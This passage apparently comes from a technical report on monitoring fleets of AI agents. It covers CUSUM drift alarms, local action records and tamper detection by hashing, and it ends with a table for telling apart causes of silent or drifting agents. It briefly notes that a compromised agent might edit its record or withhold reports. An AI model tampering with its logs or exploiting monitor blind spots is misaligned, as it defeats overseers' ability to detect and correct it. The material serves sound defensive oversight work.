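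An early warning can prevent much of this loss. When an agent's CUSUM total passes 4.6, its host could stop overwriting the record, which requires no upload. An agent drifting at 0.5 an hour would reach that level after about 37 hours on average, and only about 100 healthy agents would be above it at any time. The host could also keep tool names, destinations and file identifiers for months, since they take up little space.

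Local records have weaknesses that central ones don't. Hindsight's records survive an application crash but not a hardware failure, so if a host's hardware fails, the record that would explain the failure may be lost. A compromised agent might also edit its record or fill the memory with useless output. Storing the record under a separate account helps, as does attaching a hash of it to each state report so that the overseer can detect later changes.

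Later work has taken up parts of the idea. VictoriaMetrics (2026), a monitoring company, describes a version for OpenTelemetry and claims, based on its own benchmark, that it uses much less network traffic, processing and memory than central filtering. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) describes a database for agents' records that operators can use to find a cost spike across many runs and trace it to a particular model or tool call. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) still treats storing and retrieving such records in enough detail for debugging as a research problem. Nobody seems to have published measurements like Hindsight's for a large fleet of AI agents.

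### Separating causes that look alike

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sends heartbeats but no state reports | Stable behaviour, a faulty score or withheld reports | Compare the agent's last-reported state with records from the services it uses |
| One agent sends nothing | A crash, a cut link or a stopped reporter | Contact the agent by another route and look for recent actions at its tools |
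| All agents on one server go silent | A failed server, relay or link | Contact the server directly, then the relay |
| Many scores shift in the same direction | A model update, a new workload or a change in the scoring software | Give the same inputs to a frozen copy and score both results with the old software |
| Many sound agents trigger alarms | A poor reference or a harmless change in workload | Run the alarm on approved records, using the same sample sizes as in live use |
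| No alarms for weeks | A healthy fleet, a threshold set too high or a dead monitor | Insert a change large enough that the alarm should detect it |
| Drills succeed in replay but fail on the live system | Lost messages or a faulty installation | Send numbered test reports through the live system and find where they stop |
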